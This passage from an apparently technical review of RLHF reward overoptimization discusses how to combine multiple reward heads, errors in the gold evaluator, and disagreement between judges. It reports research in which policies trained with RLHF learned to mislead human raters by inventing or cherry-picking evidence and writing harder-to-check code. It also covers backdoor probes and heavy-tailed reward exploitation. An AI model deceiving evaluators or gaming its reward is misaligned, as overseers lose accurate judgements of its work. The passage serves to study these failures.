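$$23.19\,a > 24.51\,(1-a), \qquad \text{or } a > 0.514$$

Including the two earlier adaptive methods from the same experiment gives three possible winners:

| Weight on accuracy in the gold score | Best training method |
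|---|---|
| Below about 16% | More weight on heads with low scores |
| About 16% to 73% | More weight on heads that are improving |
| Above about 73% | AMRP |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that AMRP achieves the strongest trade-offs, but for this model that holds only if accuracy counts for nearly three quarters of the total. That weighting may well be reasonable for mathematics, but it is a value judgement that measuring the policies cannot settle. The threshold also depends on the model. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, AMRP beats fixed weights once accuracy counts for more than 19% of the total.

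A gate on correctness has a similar advantage when correctness is also the gold score, as in Li and colleagues' main comparison. Reporting every component separately lets readers apply their own weights. If researchers also name an overall winner, they should choose the weights before training and report how far those weights could change before another rule won.

### When two evaluators rank the rules differently

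Changing the evaluator can reverse a ranking even when all the heads have the same target. In experiments with reward models from different families, Wang and colleagues trained one group of policies on a single proxy and another on the minimum of two proxies. They computed gold scores and also had two Gemma 4 judges compare each policy's responses with the starting policy's on 300 prompts.

| Training reward | Gold score (standard deviations) | Win rate according to the judges | Tokens per response |
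|---|---|---|---|
| One proxy | 1.67 | 66.6% | 424 |
| Minimum of two proxies | 1.78 | 61.4% | 728 |

Training on the minimum worked according to the gold score, and it also lowered the capture index from 0.41 to 0.22. But the judges rated the resulting policies worse than those trained on one proxy.

Length is the most obvious possible explanation, since the minimum made responses 72% longer. But in the single-proxy runs, gold scores rose by only about 0.06 standard deviations for each unit increase in the logarithm of length. On that estimate, the extra length would account for about 0.03 of the 0.11 gain. The judges' verdict is also uncertain, because only two runs used the minimum and their win rates varied considerably. Wang and colleagues collected no human ratings that could settle the question.

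The judges and the gold score disagreed here even though they had agreed on about 86% of calibration pairs. Two evaluators that disagree on 14% of pairs can give the same policy win rates up to 14 points apart, and the gap between these two training methods was only about 5 points. Across all nine training conditions, the rank correlation between gold scores and the judges' win rates works out at about 0.48. Six of those conditions used gold scores in training, so the gold score was no longer a neutral measure for them. Even so, high agreement on individual pairs is weak evidence that two evaluators will rank combination rules in the same order.

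### Errors the gold evaluator shares with the heads

Suppose the large reward model used as the gold evaluator overrates apologies by 0.4 points, and the tone head learns the same error from its labels. If apologies spread from 10% to 60% of responses, the average proxy and gold scores both rise by 0.2. The gap between them doesn't change, and the rise is counted as an improvement. A combination rule that encourages apologies will then look better than one that discourages them.

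In the standard pipeline, the proxies learn from the gold model's labels, so they are likely to share its errors. Gao and colleagues also started all their reward models from pretrained GPT-3 models. They warn that results from the synthetic setting might not transfer to real RLHF because reward models are substantially correlated with one another.

Adding a gold model from another model family can expose errors that come from pretraining. Wang and colleagues found that their Qwen-based gold model rated Qwen responses about 0.05 standard deviations higher than their Llama-based one did, which is small compared with the policies' gains. Their main comparisons between model families had the same direction under both gold models.

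This check can't detect errors that both gold models learned from the same data. Both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so they probably learned from much the same preferences. They agreed on 91.4% of calibration pairs, while the judges agreed with the gold score on about 86%. Shared errors could explain the difference, but reward models might also agree more with each other because they score responses in the same way. A gold model with different training data as well as a different base model would be a stronger check.

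### Errors that change as the policy changes

A constant error can't bend a gold curve, but an error tied to a particular habit can. Let $s(t)$ be the share of responses with that habit at step $t$, $b$ the gold evaluator's constant error, and $c$ its extra error on those responses:

$$G(t) = H(t) + b + c\,s(t)$$

If $c = -0.5$ and the habit spreads from 10% to 70% of responses, the gold score falls by 0.3 even if people would see no change in quality. With $c = +0.5$, the same spread would hide a real decline of 0.3.

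Yang and colleagues look for a falling gold score alongside a rising proxy score. This test rules out $b$ but not $c$, so they also examined the responses. Late in the science run without dropout, every response reached the length limit, and many were presumably cut off. The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its word choices are, averaged 0.295 over steps 300 to 600, compared with 0.347 for the policy trained with dropout. Neither measurement depends on a judge, and both confirm that the policy's behaviour changed, but they don't show how much quality was lost.

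Human ratings from several checkpoints would test the gold evaluator more directly. If the evaluator agreed with people on 86% of pairs early in training and 76% later, its errors probably changed with the policy. Detecting a drop of that size with 80% probability takes about 240 pairs at each checkpoint. The direction of the disagreements also matters. If the gold evaluator mostly scores the later checkpoint's response higher where people prefer the earlier one's, the gold curve understates the damage.

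Pan, He and colleagues (2024), whom Wang and colleagues cite, found some evidence of such changes. When one model both wrote and evaluated text, its evaluations drifted away from human judgement.

### When people are misled too

Human ratings are a poor check if training has made wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. A policy based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and a policy based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs. The researchers trained each policy with PPO and had people judge its outputs on 250 questions from before and after training, without telling them which policy produced each output.

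The 35 people who judged the reading answers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. The 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run the code. Everyone earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
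| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The policies' correctness barely changed. In the first row, people did worse than chance. The reading policy learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers. The programming policy wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

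The programming reward would have passed a common validation check, agreement with human judgements. It gave 1 point to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and these scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, close to the 0.63 between two people's judgements. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with human judgements. An evaluator can therefore agree with people almost as well as they agree with one another and still be a bad target for training, because it misses the same errors they do.

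A human comparison of combination rules could favor one policy over another that is equally accurate. Suppose two policies are each right half the time, and people accept 80% of right answers from both. They accept 40% of the first policy's wrong answers and 65% of the second's. The second policy then gets an approval rate of 72.5%, compared with 60% for the first.

The experiment is stronger evidence against hurried ratings than against human judgement in general. Raters had only three minutes to check passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, while the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The policies were small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect may differ in size for current models. A human check should give raters enough time and include questions with known answers, to compare how often they accept wrong answers from each policy.

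Agreement between gold evaluators and people is usually measured on individual responses or pairs. This is true of the verdicts from physicians and other experts in the rubric experiments and of the votes on Reddit stories. Testing the ranking of policies would mean training policies under two rules and asking people to compare their responses. If people preferred one policy 55% of the time, about 780 comparisons on different prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. A whole gold curve requires far more labels, so the best use of human ratings may be to check the final comparison.

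### Flaws that nobody planted

A planted flaw tests whether a method can handle that flaw and others like it. Such results can transfer badly to flaws that nobody planted. Wen and colleagues tried to detect flawed outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states. The probe scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. It did no better than chance on the errors that arose from ordinary RLHF.

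That result concerns detection, but the same problem can arise in tests of combination rules. If an experimenter plants a CHERRL-style bonus in only one of several heads, the test is close to the ideal case for taking the minimum across heads. A natural error, such as giving too much credit to confident claims, may affect every head, so success on the planted flaw would be weak evidence that the rule can handle natural ones.

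The best check is to repeat the experiment with natural errors on a task that has an exact checker. But a checker measures only what a program can test. A rule that preserves correctness in mathematics may do nothing for tone in conversation. A checker can also be incomplete. The programming problems averaged 34 tests each, and a program could pass them all and still fail on another input.

### Rare, enormous errors

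Some flaws are too rare to appear in any sampled response, so a gold curve contains no sign of them. As the earlier example of a hugely overrated response showed, a KL limit doesn't always keep the policy away from them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail when the proxy score $U$ has a heavy upper tail, meaning that the probability of a high score falls more slowly than any exponential:

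$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(U > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

To see why this matters, imagine a policy that behaves normally except that a share $\alpha = 1/x$ of its responses score above $x$. If the starting policy produces such responses with probability $q$, the divergence is

$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}$$

In each case below, the change raises the average proxy score by about 1 to 2 points:

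| Threshold $x$ | Divergence with a heavy tail, $q = 1/x^2$ | Divergence with a light tail, $q = e^{-x}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 nats | 0.68 nats |
| 100 | 0.036 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.006 nats | 0.99 nats |

With a heavy tail, raising the threshold allows the same gain with almost no KL divergence. By making $\alpha$ a larger multiple of $1/x$, the policy can reach any average proxy score within any KL limit above zero. If the high scores come from errors, true quality hardly changes. With a light tail, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain in proxy score.

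Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty leads to policies of ever higher quality if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of quality. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on length, which is related to quality.

Heavy-tailed errors are a problem for selection as well as for KL penalties. Suppose the experimenter keeps only responses with a proxy score above some threshold, and the proxy's errors are independent of quality but have a much heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected responses returns to its level before selection, because nearly all extreme scores come from large errors. Independent noise can therefore make a gold curve fall. The earlier argument that it can't assumed normally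 distributed noise, which has a light tail.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly seemed safe in this respect. When Starling 7B, an open reward model, scored 16,000 responses from Llama-7B-chat, the scores were roughly normally distributed. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers then searched for strings with extremely high scores. Returning the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have added about 13.35 nats of divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points.

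This evidence covers only two reward models, and their light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that their errors are light-tailed too. The theorem shows that harmful policies with low KL divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They suggest light-tailed rewards as an alternative to bounded ones.

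The combination rule also matters. The minimum exceeds $x$ only if every head does, so one head with a light upper tail gives the minimum a light upper tail. Under the mean, one head with a heavy tail can be enough to cause the problem. An experimenter can search for extreme scores in each head and in the combined reward, as the researchers did with Starling, but failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist.

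### Larger models, more seeds, longer runs

Most of these experiments used small models and few runs. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes. Wang and colleagues used policies and proxies with 1 to 2 billion parameters, with two or three runs per condition. Yang and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, all from the Qwen3 family and almost all with a single run per setting.

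The ranking of methods can change with model size, even within one model family. In the dropout experiment, removing 50% of the criteria gave the best late gold score in both subjects at 8 billion parameters. At 4 billion, 30% dropout scored higher than 50% in science (47.0 to 43.7). At 1.7 billion, 30% scored higher than 50% in medicine (18.0 to 16.3), and 50% was no better than using all the criteria.

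These reversals may be chance, because two runs with identical settings differed by 3.1 points. That implies a standard deviation of roughly 2.2 points between runs, so an experimenter would need about 19 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. The estimate of the standard deviation is rough because it comes from only two runs, but three seeds are clearly too few to detect differences this small.

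Short experiments can miss overoptimization. In one run by Wang and colleagues, the capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. An experimenter who stopped at step 50 would have concluded that nearly all of the proxy gain was real.

The quality of the heads also limits what carries over. When Wang and colleagues applied best-of-64 sampling, proxies that had learned from 5,000 pairs had an average capture index of 0.42. Quadrupling the training data lowered the index to 0.25, and quadrupling it again lowered it to 0.17. Deliberately weak heads make overoptimization easier to study, but they may exaggerate how much a protective rule would help a developer with better heads.

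The heavy formatting that the Qwen proxy encouraged also appears in released models. In public checkpoints of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that formatting became more common during preference training, by 15 to 24 percentage points. This is evidence that the testbed is realistic, but it doesn't show that the extra formatting made the responses worse.

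More capable policies might also fail in ways these experiments could not produce. Gao and colleagues write that their models weren't powerful enough to actively manipulate the proxy. They expect that future models might be, and warn that the curves they measured may then no longer hold.
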